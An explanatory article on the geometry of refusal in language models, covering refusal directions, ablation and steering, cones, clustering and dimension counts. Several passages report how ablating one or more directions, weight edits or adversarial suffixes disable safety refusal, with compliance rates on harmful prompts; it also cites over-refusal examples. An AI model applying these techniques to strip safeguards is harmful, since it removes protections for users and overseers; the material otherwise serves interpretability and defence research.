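# How many dimensions does refusal occupy in a language model?

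## What does it mean for refusal to have a number of dimensions?

In research on language models, refusal is when a chat model declines a request instead of carrying it out. After a model has learned to predict text, developers fine-tune it to follow instructions and to decline those that would cause harm. Declining a harmful request is called a safety refusal. The same training tends to produce over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Models also decline requests for reasons that have little to do with harm, such as missing information or a task beyond their abilities.

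Researchers can look for refusal in the numbers a model computes between reading a request and writing a reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction in each of 13 open chat models that was enough to switch safety refusal off and on. Later work disputes how general that result is. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, report several directions and whole cones of them. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, find different directions for different kinds of refusal. Estimates now range from one dimension to more than five, partly because the studies count different things.

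### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation for each token position. In Qwen2.5, an open model family, this vector has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version.

The activations form what researchers call the residual stream, a running sum for each token. The sum starts as a vector that stands for the token itself. Every layer then reads the sum and adds two contributions, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a small feed-forward network (the MLP), which works on a single position:

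x̃ = x + attention output

next x = x̃ + MLP output

What one layer adds stays in the sum for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Changing the activation at one point can therefore alter everything downstream, including the reply.

An activation with d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions. A direction is a unit vector r in that space, and the dot product r · x measures how far the activation x extends along it. Much of this research assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts as directions, so that a larger dot product means the concept is more strongly present. A subspace contains all weighted sums of a set of directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in the set. A cone contains only the sums with non-negative weights. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate the whole plane as a subspace,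 but only its upper right quarter as a cone.

To find a direction for refusal, researchers usually begin with a contrast set: two groups of prompts or responses, one that goes with refusal and one that does not. They record the activations of both groups at the same layer and token position and subtract one average from the other:

d = (average activation, refusal group) − (average activation, other group)

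This difference in means has a length as well as a direction. Dividing d by its length gives the unit vector r.

### Ablation and addition

A difference between two groups shows only that their activations differ. To find out whether a direction affects refusal, researchers intervene on it while the model runs. Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

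The dot product gives the length of that part, and multiplying it by r gives the vector to subtract. The result, x′, satisfies r · x′ = 0. Replacing r with −r doesn't change x′ because the two minus signs cancel.

With several orthogonal directions, one subtracts each part in the same way. If the directions overlap, this would subtract the shared part twice. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, avoid the problem by stacking the directions as the rows of a matrix V and projecting out the whole subspace at once:

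P = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)†V,  x′ = (I − P) x

Here † denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that also copes with redundant rows, and I is the identity matrix.

Addition pushes the activation along the direction:

x′ = x + αr

The number α sets how much of r is added, and here the sign of r matters. If adding r induces refusal, adding −r works against it. With several directions the formula becomes x′ = x + α₁r₁ + … + αₖrₖ. The added terms sum to a single vector, so a larger subspace gives the experimenter more vectors to choose from, but each intervention still moves x along one line.

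Ablation tests whether the model can still refuse without the direction, and addition tests whether the direction is enough to cause refusal. Arditi and colleagues ablate the direction at every layer and token position because later layers could otherwise reintroduce it. They add the vector at every token position, but only at the layer they took it from.

### The single-direction result

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen Chat, Yi Chat, Gemma, Llama-2 Chat and Llama-3 Instruct) and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues compared 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones and computed a difference in means at every layer for each template token between the user's instruction and the model's reply. From these candidate vectors, they used smaller held-out sets to pick the one whose ablation lowered refusal most, among those that also induced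 refusal when added and barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent little more than the first word of a refusal, such as "I". The selected layer ranged from about a quarter of the way up Llama-2 70B to more than three quarters of the way up Qwen 72B.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Ablating the selected direction sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe responses. Adding the difference in means increased refusals on 100 harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. After ablation, scores on most general benchmarks stayed within the margin of error, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell for all 13 models.

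Arditi and colleagues write that refusal is "mediated by a one-dimensional subspace". They mean that each model has a line in activation space that is both necessary for refusal, by the ablation test, and sufficient for it, by the addition test. They describe the work as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how best to extract the direction. The result leaves open whether other lines would also pass these tests, and whether harmful and harmless requests differ along other lines too. It also leaves open what the direction represents, since Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a functional label and allow that it may stand for something like harm or danger.

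One direction was enough to change refusal in every model, but the strength of the effect varied with the model and the conditions. In a separate test on 159 harmful requests, the team built the ablation permanently into the weights, a change they prove equivalent to ablating during a run. Llama-2 7B then had a compliance rate (the share of harmful prompts that the model answers) of 22.6% with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and 79.9% without it. Qwen 7B's rate was 79.2% with its system prompt and 74.8% without it. When the team instead added the vector, they measured the average log-odds that a reply to a harmless validation prompt would open with a typical refusal word, with zero meaning even odds. The result was 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only 0.1 in Llama-3 70B.

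Some evidence for the direction comes from changing only the prompt, without editing the activations. In Qwen 1.8B, harmful instructions produced activations that pointed strongly along the direction, even with random text appended. An adversarial suffix, a string optimised to make the model comply, brought the activations close to those of harmless instructions. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. This suggests that the model uses the direction in its normal processing, though the team examined only one model and one suffix.

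### Three things to count

How many dimensions refusal has in a given model depends on whether the number describes the activations, the interventions needed, or the interventions that would work.

Geometric dimension is the number of directions in which refusal-related activations, or the difference vectors between them, spread. Measuring it requires no intervention on the model. Even a little noise spreads real data into every available dimension, so researchers set a cut-off. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), for example, counts how many principal components account for 80% of the variance. Principal components are orthogonal directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. By this count, over-refusal takes up substantially more directions than refusal of harmful requests. Such a count can include directions that don't affect whether the model refuses.

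Control dimension is the smallest number of directions needed to switch refusal on and off. Wang and colleagues call it steering dimensionality and look for two signs of it. Up to that number, each further direction should improve control, or at least not reduce it, under both addition and ablation. Beyond it, extra directions should improve control little or not at all. Control dimension depends on what counts as reliable control and on which refusals are considered, since a subspace that controls safety refusal may fail on a model instructed to refuse everything.

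Cone dimension is the largest number of orthogonal directions that span a cone in which every direction controls refusal by itself. Wollschläger and colleagues, who find such cones by optimisation, write an N-dimensional cone as

{λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0}, without the zero vector,

where the bᵢ are orthogonal unit vectors. They exclude negative weights because a negative amount of a refusal-inducing direction would work against refusal. Every direction in the cone, including the mixtures, should induce refusal when added and suppress it when ablated.

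Control dimension is thus a minimum, like the number of keys needed to open a door, and cone dimension is a maximum, like the number of different keys that can each open it alone. A model can have a control dimension of one and a cone dimension of five, so two studies that report those numbers need not contradict each other.

### An example in three coordinates

Take an invented model whose activations have only three coordinates, h = (h₁, h₂, h₃). It refuses when h₁ + h₂ exceeds a threshold of 1.5. The coordinate h₃ varies with the topic of the request and has no effect on refusal. Six requests produce these activations:

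| Request | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₁ + h₂ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | refusal |
| Harmful 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | refusal |
| Harmful 3 | 2 | 2 | −4 | 4 | refusal |
| Harmless 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | answer |
| Harmless 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | answer |
| Harmless 3 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | answer |

The activations spread over all three dimensions. Their principal components lie along h₃, with 70.6% of the variance, along (1, 1, 0), with 17.6%, and along (1, −1, 0), with 11.8%. If we keep just enough components to explain 80% of the variance, we get two dimensions, but the larger one, h₃, is the topic, which has no effect on refusal.

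Difference vectors give yet another count, which depends on how the requests are paired. Pairing each harmful request with the harmless request of the same number makes all three differences (2, 2, 0), so the geometric dimension is one. Pairing Harmful 1 with Harmless 2, Harmful 2 with Harmless 3 and Harmful 3 with Harmless 1 gives the differences (4, 0, 0), (1, 3, 6) and (1, 3, −6), which span three dimensions. The model and the six activations are the same in both cases.

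One direction nevertheless controls the outcome. The difference in means is (2, 2, 0), which points along (1, 1, 0). Ablating that direction turns Harmful 1 from (3, 1, 2) into (1, −1, 2), and it brings h₁ + h₂ to zero for every request, so the model answers all six. Adding (1, 1, 0) raises h₁ + h₂ by 2, so the model refuses all six. The control dimension is one. (Ablation switches refusal off here because zero lies below the threshold. If the threshold were negative, the same operation would make the model refuse everything.)

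Addition is far less selective about direction than this suggests. Adding any vector (a, b, c) changes h₁ + h₂ by a + b, which is the vector's dot product with (1, 1, 0). Half of all possible directions have a positive component along (1, 1, 0), and adding a vector in any of them pushes the model towards refusal. Adding (1, 0, 5) works, even though it points mostly along the topic direction. Poorly aligned vectors need a larger multiple to cross the threshold, and large multiples degrade the text in real models, so fewer directions work in practice. Still, in the example, the orthogonal directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3 all have a positive component along (1, 1, 0), and so does every non-negative mixture of them. Someone who tested by addition alone would therefore report a three-dimensional cone in a model whose refusal depends on a single direction.

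This cone fails the ablation test. Removing the direction (2, −1, 2)/3 from Harmful 1 leaves (1, 2, 0), whose first two coordinates still sum to 3, so the model still refuses. No other pair of orthogonal directions would pass either. If a direction makes an angle θ with (1, 1, 0), ablating it leaves the harmful requests with an average h₁ + h₂ of 4 − 4cos²θ. If all three requests are to end up at 1.5 or below, their average must be too, so cos²θ must be at least 0.625. The values of cos²θ for two orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so they cannot both reach 0.625, and the cone dimension is therefore one.

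If the threshold rises to 3.5 and nothing else changes, the model treats the six requests as before, but the harmful ones clear the threshold by only 0.5. Ablating (1, 0, 0) lowers their values of h₁ + h₂ to 1, 3 and 2, so the model answers all of them. Ablating (0, 1, 0) or any non-negative mixture of the two directions also works, and adding enough of any of these directions induces refusal. The cone dimension is now at least two, but the control dimension is still one, and refusal still depends only on h₁ + h₂. On its own, a cone of several dimensions is therefore weak evidence that a model has several separate mechanisms for refusal.

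In a real network, intervening along a direction can control a behaviour even if the network does not normally use that direction to produce it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from another input. Their toy network, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) restates it, writes its input along (1, 0, 1) and reads its output along (0, 2, 1). The activation's first coordinate varies with the input but does not affect the output, while the second would affect the output but is always zero. Patching along (1, 1, 0) carries variation from the first coordinate into the second, so the output changes just as if the network had received the other input.

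### Why the number matters

People who monitor models often rely on linear probes, which are classifiers that use a weighted sum of the activation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses them to detect harmful content while a model writes. A probe trained on one kind of refusal may miss another that lies along a different direction. For hardening a model against attack, the important number is how many directions an attacker must remove to disable refusal. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that having several refusal features doesn't protect a model if ablating one of them still disables refusal. They train models to learn new ways to refuse after the old ones are removed.

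## How many directions do differences in means give?

The difference in means, d = μ_H − μ_B, is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, so it is always a single vector, however the model refuses. For example, a hypothetical model with two coordinates might refuse whenever either exceeds 1. Half of the harmful prompts produce the activation (4, 0), the other half produce (0, 4), and the harmless prompts all produce (0, 0). The difference in means is then (2, 2). Ablating that direction turns (4, 0) into (2, −2), whose first coordinate is still above 1, so the model still refuses. No other single direction stops refusal on both halves, so the experimenter has to remove two.

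So Arditi and colleagues' evidence that refusal is one-dimensional comes from how each model's behavior changed when they ablated and added its vector, not from extracting only one vector per model.

### What two groups can define

More sophisticated linear comparisons of the two groups have the same limit. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) study concept erasure, which alters activations so that a classifier can no longer detect a concept in them. They prove that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average activation. Part of the proof shows why equal averages prevent a linear classifier from doing better. Its average output over a class equals its output at the class average, and with a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, variation within a class can only raise the expected loss. The classifier therefore does at best as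 well as it would if every activation were at its class average, and if those averages are equal, it cannot distinguish the classes.

To hide k classes from linear classifiers, one therefore has to remove the differences between k averages. Let class j make up a share pⱼ of the prompts and have the average activation μⱼ, and let μ be the average over all prompts. The vectors to remove are

p₁(μ₁ − μ), …, pₖ(μₖ − μ)

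These vectors add up to zero because μ is the weighted average of the μⱼ. Each one is therefore determined by the others, so together they span at most k − 1 dimensions. With one harmful and one harmless class, both vectors are multiples of d, and there is only one dimension to remove. In an experiment on BERT, an older language model, Belrose and colleagues erased information about 18 parts of speech, which removed 17 dimensions.

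The limit of k − 1 independent directions comes from the number of labels, k. With two labels, comparing means can give only one direction, even if refusal occupies more than one dimension in the model.

Two classes can also differ when their averages are equal. Suppose a linear score takes the values 1, 1 and −2 equally often in one class and is always 0 in the other. Both classes average zero, yet a member of the first scores higher two times out of three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about ranking measures in general. The classes may also differ in variance. *MANCE* (2026), another paper on concept erasure, removes two further directions along which the class variances differ most, because a nonlinear classifier could otherwise still recognise the concept. A language model's layers are nonlinear too, so a model could in principle base refusal on something that differences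 in means don't capture.

### Removing one classifier after another

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is an older erasure method that can return many directions from only two classes. It trains a linear classifier to tell the classes apart, projects out the classifier's weight vector, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats this until no classifier succeeds.

The number of rounds is a poor estimate of dimension because a classifier's weight vector may not point along d. If it doesn't, projecting it out leaves part of d in place, which the next classifier can use. In the part-of-speech experiment, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

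In *Removing refusal in LLMs*, Rocchetti (2026) compared INLP with the difference in means on five chat models of 1.8 to 8 billion parameters. The first INLP direction was close to the difference in means, and adding either one to the activations had comparable effects in most of the models, though not in Qwen 1.8B. Projecting out all the INLP directions removed refusal, but not consistently better than ablating the single direction. It also made Qwen and Yi worse at predicting ordinary text. Rocchetti concludes that the additional directions contribute "noise more than signal".

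This is weak evidence that extra directions add little. The work is a preliminary course project without peer review. It detects refusals partly by matching phrases, and Rocchetti warns that INLP might do better with other settings. The comparison also puts all harmful prompts in one class, so it cannot show whether different kinds of harmful prompt have different directions.

### Splitting the harmful prompts

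To get more vectors from averages, researchers divide the harmful prompts into k groups and subtract the same harmless average from each:

dᵢ = μᵢ − μ_B,  for i = 1, …, k

The original d is the average of these vectors, weighted by group size. The k harmful groups and the harmless prompts make k + 1 classes, so the vectors can span up to k dimensions. In the two-coordinate model above, splitting the harmful prompts into their two halves gives the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), and ablating both directions disables refusal.

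A split can also produce directions that differ for reasons unrelated to refusal. The three-coordinate model in the previous section refused when h₁ + h₂ exceeded a threshold, while h₃ varied with the topic. Its harmless requests average (0, 0, 0). Suppose we group Harmful 1 and Harmful 2, which have the same value of h₃, and put Harmful 3 in a second group. Subtracting the harmless mean from each group's mean gives (2, 2, 2) and (2, 2, −4). Their dot product is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0, so the directions are orthogonal, even though refusal in this model depends on a single direction. If we instead compare each group with the harmless requests that share its value of h₃, both differences become (2, 2, 0).

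The simplest way to split the prompts is by topic, using the labels that come with a dataset. SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse, has 45 categories within four broad domains. Joad and colleagues use labels like these to find directions for 11 refusal categories. Clustering groups the prompts by their activations instead of their labels. The k-means algorithm starts with k points in activation space and matches each activation with the nearest point. It then moves each point to the average of the activations matched to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

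### Self-organising maps

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, use a self-organising map, a relative of k-means whose points sit on a grid. The points are known as neurons, though they are simply vectors in activation space. The method has five steps:

1. Choose the layer whose difference in means lowers the probability of a refusal most when ablated. Record the activations at the last token of the prompt for 4,000 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 6,000 ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca.
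2. Average the harmless activations to get μ_B.
3. Place 16 neurons, arranged as a 4 × 4 grid, in activation space. Draw a harmful activation x at random, find the nearest neuron, and move every neuron w towards x by the rule w ← w + αθ(x − w). Here α is the step size, and θ is largest for the nearest neuron and falls with distance from it on the grid. Repeat this many times.
4. Subtract μ_B from each neuron, which gives 16 candidate directions.
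5. Search for the k candidates that, when ablated together, make the model comply with the most harmful prompts in a validation set, according to a judge model.

The map differs from k-means because the factor θ also moves the nearest neuron's neighbours, which keeps similar regions next to each other on the grid. Piras and colleagues make this effect very local. With the usual Gaussian formula, the nearest neuron gets a weight of 1 and a neuron one grid step away gets about 0.004, so their map should behave much like k-means with 16 clusters.

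With a single neuron, the method reduces to the ordinary difference in means. That neuron is always the nearest one, so θ = 1 and the rule becomes

w ← (1 − α)w + αx

Piras and colleagues observe that this is a step of stochastic gradient descent on the average of ½‖w − x‖², which is smallest when w is the mean of the harmful activations. On average, each step multiplies the gap between w and the mean by 1 − α. The random draws keep w moving, and its expected squared distance from the mean settles at αV/(2 − α), where V is the sum of the variances of the harmful activations' coordinates. A smaller step size α therefore brings w closer to the mean. If α is 1/t at step t and each activation is drawn once, w is the running average and ends exactly at μ_H. Subtracting μ_B then gives d.

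Piras and colleagues tested the method on eight models with 159 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark. The table gives compliance rates as percentages. Where different numbers of directions tie for the best rate, it lists the smallest number.

| Model | No ablation | Difference in means | Two map directions | Best set | Directions in best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 59.1 | 7 |
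| Llama-3 8B | 0.0 | 15.1 | 82.4 | 88.1 | 6 |
| Qwen 7B | 43.4 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 88.1 | 5 |
| Qwen 14B | 45.6 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 91.8 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.5 | 88.1 | 89.3 | 93.7 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1 | 78.0 | 89.3 | 96.0 | 7 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 7.2 | 38.9 | 93.1 | 96.3 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B RR | 0.0 | 5.0 | 16.4 | 25.8 | 5 |

Mistral 7B RR is a version of Mistral 7B with a defence that reroutes the activations of harmful requests. The Llama-2 baseline is unusually low. Arditi and colleagues reported 22.6%, which Piras and colleagues could not reproduce.

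In every model, several map directions beat the single difference in means. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from having more directions, because the search picks the best of 16 candidates by their effect on compliance, while the difference in means goes through no comparable search. Piras and colleagues report no run that searches for the best single candidate, but they did try a single direction found with the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues. In Gemma-2 it reached 91.8%, close to the 93.1% of two map directions, so a better choice of direction might account for most of the gain there. In Llama-3 it reached only 32.1%, so one better direction was not enough with that method.

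Many of the later gains are also small. Each prompt accounts for 0.6 percentage points, and with 159 prompts, a compliance rate of 90% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Using seven directions instead of three makes Llama-3 comply with three more prompts. Llama-2 is the clearest exception. Its compliance rate rises from 7.5% with two directions to 45.9% with four and 59.1% with seven.

The map directions overlap, in some models heavily. Most cosines between them are near 1 in Qwen2.5 3B, while the lowest in Llama-3 is 0.17. (The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal.) Seven directions with cosines near 1 still span seven dimensions in the strict sense, but they differ only slightly, and those differences could be sampling noise.

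### When is a second vector real?

Two random samples of the same kind of prompt give slightly different vectors, because each average depends on which prompts are in the sample. Suppose we estimate the same difference d twice, each time from a fresh sample of n harmful and n harmless prompts:

d̂₁ = d + e₁,  d̂₂ = d + e₂

The errors e₁ and e₂ are independent and average to zero. Let D be the squared length of d, and let T be the total variance of the harmful activations plus that of the harmless ones. Averaging n activations divides the variance by n, so each error has an expected squared length of T/n. The expected dot product of the two estimates is D, because the terms that contain errors average to zero. The expected squared length of each estimate is D + T/n. Dividing the dot product by the lengths gives

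cosine ≈ D / (D + T/n)

The approximation works well when the noise spreads over many coordinates. With T = 16D, the cosine between two estimates of the same direction is 0.67 for 32 prompts per group, 0.89 for 128 and 0.97 for 512. So if a researcher computes one direction for fraud and another for violence, using 32 prompts per group, and their cosine is 0.67, both may be estimates of the same direction.

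A ratio of 16 is plausible for real steering vectors, though the evidence comes from behaviours other than refusal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 samples. For most datasets the cosine exceeds 0.9 with 100 samples and 0.95 with 150. If the small samples were separate from the reference, a cosine of 0.9 at 100 samples corresponds to T ≈ 19D. If they were part of it, the figure is about 31D. (Those vectors average differences between paired activations, so T here is the variance of the differences.)

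Sharing the harmless prompts between two estimates raises the cosine, because the same error in μ_B enters both. If T_B is the harmless group's part of T, the formula becomes

cosine ≈ (D + T_B/n) / (D + T/n)

With 32 prompts per group, T = 16D and half of the variance in each group, the cosine rises from 0.67 to 0.83. The same effect makes different directions look more alike than they are. Joad and colleagues estimate each average from 32 prompts and use the same harmless pool for most categories, so both effects apply to their cosines. Where they had enough data, they drew independent sets of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts to check that the direction for a category was stable.

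A split-half check measures the noise directly. It randomly divides the harmful and the harmless prompts into two halves, computes a direction from each half, and takes the cosine c between the two directions. This understates the stability of the full estimate because each half has only n/2 prompts per group. By the formula above, two independent full-size estimates would have a cosine of 2c/(1 + c), so a split-half cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.67. If s₁ and s₂ are these full-size values for two categories, and the categories have separate harmless samples, dividing the cosine between their directions by √(s₁s₂) corrects for noise on average. For example, an observed cosine of 0.5 with s₁ = s₂ = 0.67 suggests a true cosine of about 0.75. If the corrected value is close to 1, the data give no reason to count a second direction.

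The bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from the same prompts, is a more lenient check. All the resamples inherit the error of the original sample, so two of them have a cosine of about

(D + T/n) / (D + 2T/n)

The expected cosine between difference-in-means directions from two bootstrap resamples never falls below 0.5, even if the true difference is zero. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) bootstraps refusal directions from 256 prompts, using 64 resamples. The cosines stay above 0.9 in Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B, but fall to between 0.7 and 0.8 in the early-to-middle layers of post-trained versions of Qwen3 8B. If these are cosines between pairs of resamples, a value of 0.75 corresponds to 0.67 between independent samples.

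### Choosing the number of groups

A vector can be stable even if the split that produced it was arbitrary. Suppose the harmful activations form a single bell curve along some line, with no separate groups. Cutting the curve in the middle gives two halves whose averages each lie 0.8 standard deviations from the centre. With more prompts, both averages become more precise, so the two vectors pass a split-half check. Raising k doesn't reveal the problem, because the best fit with more clusters always brings the activations at least as close to their cluster centres, until every prompt has its own cluster.

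Researchers therefore need another criterion for choosing k. One is the silhouette score, which compares each activation's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean better separation. For SORRY-Bench prompts, Piras and colleagues obtained 0.408 with a 2 × 2 map and −0.168 with the benchmark's four domains. The negative score shows that the domains overlap heavily in activation space. But the comparison favours the map, because the map formed its groups using the same distances that the score measures. A fairer test would fit the clusters on one set of prompts and score them on another. It would also compare several values of k, including k = 1, for which the silhouette score is undefined.

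Piras and colleagues chose a 4 × 4 grid based on its results and the size of the search. On Llama-2, the best four directions from a 3 × 3 grid gave a compliance rate of 35.1% on validation prompts, compared with 54.7% for the 4 × 4 grid. A 5 × 5 grid did about as well as the 4 × 4 one but made the search much larger. They stopped at seven directions partly because of computing time, so the "best set" sizes in the table depend on the grid and the search as well as on the model.

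## How do principal components and effective rank produce a number?

Splitting the harmful prompts into k groups gives up to k directions, but researchers have to choose k. Many instead collect a large number of vectors, such as one difference for every harmful prompt, and calculate how many directions the vectors mostly spread over. The calculation takes a matrix with one vector per row and returns a list of non-negative numbers, one for each of a set of orthogonal directions. At least four common formulas turn this list into a single count, and they can give very different answers for the same matrix.

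### Singular values and principal components

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix A as a sum of simple pieces:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,  with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0

If the rows of A are vectors in activation space, each vₖ is a direction in that space. The first, v₁, is the unit vector whose squared dot products with the rows have the largest possible sum. That sum is σ₁², where σ₁ is the first singular value. Each later vₖ does the same among directions orthogonal to all the earlier ones, and its sum is σₖ². Each uₖ is a unit vector with one entry per row, and the entries of σₖuₖ are the dot products of the rows with vₖ.

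The number of non-zero singular values is the rank of the matrix, the exact number of dimensions its rows span. The first k pieces form the best rank-k approximation to A, and the largest error in any direction is σₖ₊₁ (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2008, *Sampling from large matrices*). So if the singular values fall quickly, a few directions reproduce the rows well.

In the three-coordinate model from the first section, one way of pairing harmful and harmless requests produced the differences (4, 0, 0), (1, 3, 6) and (1, 3, −6). The matrix with these rows has squared singular values of 72, 24 and 12, which add up to 108, the sum of all the squared entries. The corresponding directions are h₃, (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Two thirds of the total therefore lies along the topic coordinate, h₃.

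Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average row from every row and then does the same calculation. The directions vₖ are now the principal components, and σₖ² divided by the number of rows is the variance along vₖ. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes PCA equivalently, as the eigenvalue decomposition of the covariance matrix. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. In the formulas below, λₖ means σₖ². Dividing every λₖ by the number of rows would not change any of the counts.

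### Four ways to count

The most common count is the number of components needed for a set share τ of the total:

K = the smallest m for which (λ₁ + … + λₘ) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) ≥ τ

The researcher chooses τ, usually between 0.8 and 0.95, and the choice can determine the result. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) applies this formula to the weight vectors of classifiers that detect kinds of harmful content. With τ = 0.95, K was 1 at all layers but one. For a second set of classifiers, trained after the first directions had been projected out, K was above 1 at every layer with τ = 0.95 but was 1 at every layer with τ = 0.84.

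The participation ratio needs no threshold:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) credits the participation ratio to Bell and Dean (1970) and Gao and colleagues (2017). If D of the eigenvalues λₖ are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, point out that adding one tiny eigenvalue changes the ratio only slightly but raises the exact rank by one.

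Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, use entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is divided. They turn the singular values into shares and take the exponential of the entropy:

pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …),  effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

The effective rank lies between 1 and the rank, and equals the rank only if all the non-zero singular values are equal. The shares come from σₖ, not σₖ², so applying the same formula to a covariance matrix, whose singular values are already squares, usually gives a lower result. In both cases, entropy gives more weight to the many small values than the participation ratio does.

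The stable rank compares the total with the largest value alone:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Rudelson and Vershynin introduced the stable rank, which they called the "numerical rank". They chose it because, unlike the exact rank, it changes little when the matrix changes slightly. According to *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024), it is also called the "effective rank". Other researchers use that name for the entropy formula or for K, so an effective rank means little without its formula.

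For any matrix, these measures come in a fixed order:

stable rank ≤ PR ≤ entropy rank from σₖ² ≤ entropy rank from σₖ ≤ rank

The first inequality holds because λ₁² + λ₂² + … is at most λ₁(λ₁ + λ₂ + …). Squaring the singular values makes the shares less even, which lowers the entropy, so the version with σₖ² is smaller. K has no fixed place in the order because it depends on τ.

### An example with five kinds of harm

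A small experiment on Llama-2 7B, posted on a forum without peer review, produced a matrix that is easy to work through. For each of five domains, the experimenters wrote 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts and computed a difference in means. The cosines between the five directions were:

| | Weapons | Cybercrime | Self-harm | Privacy | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
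| Cybercrime | 0.63 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Self-harm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Privacy | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Fraud | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1 |

Let R be the matrix whose rows are the five unit vectors. The cosine of two unit vectors is their dot product, so the table of cosines is RRᵀ, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of R. We can therefore calculate every count from the table alone.

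The eigenvalues are 3.02, 1.12, 0.37, 0.29 and 0.20. They add up to 5 because each of the five unit vectors contributes 1. The direction with eigenvalue 3.02 has a positive dot product with all five vectors, and the one with eigenvalue 1.12 separates weapons and cybercrime from the other three domains.

| Count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 5 / 3.02 | 1.7 |
| Components for 80% | 60.5% with one, 82.8% with two | 2 |
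| Participation ratio | 25 / 10.66 | 2.3 |
| Components for 90% | 82.8% with two, 90.2% with three | 3 |
| Entropy rank from σₖ² | exp(1.125) | 3.1 |
| Components for 95% | 90.2% with three, 96.0% with four | 4 |
| Entropy rank from σₖ | exp(1.473) | 4.4 |
| Rank | five non-zero singular values | 5 |

Correct calculations on the same table of cosines can thus give answers from "fewer than two" to "five", depending on the formula. Two studies' dimension counts are comparable only if both use the same formula.

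### Which matrix, and is it centred?

The counts also depend on what each row of the matrix contains. If the rows are raw activations, the components describe everything that varies between the prompts, including the task. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* applied PCA to Llama-3.1 8B's activations on tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, before counting components for over-refusal. In the middle layers, the activations clustered by task. Tasks separated more clearly than refused and answered prompts within a task, with silhouette scores reaching 0.45 and 0.17.

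Taking the difference between the two members of a pair cancels whatever they have in common. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from language models, pairs each refused response with a compliant response to a different harmful prompt from the same subcategory. The subtraction removes much of the topic, and it removes harmfulness to the extent that the two prompts are equally harmful.

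A third choice is to subtract the harmless average μ_B from the activation of every harmful prompt and use the results as the rows of a matrix. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) uses this matrix to measure stable ranks in OLMo 2, a small open model. Subtracting the same vector from every row preserves all the differences in topic between the harmful prompts.

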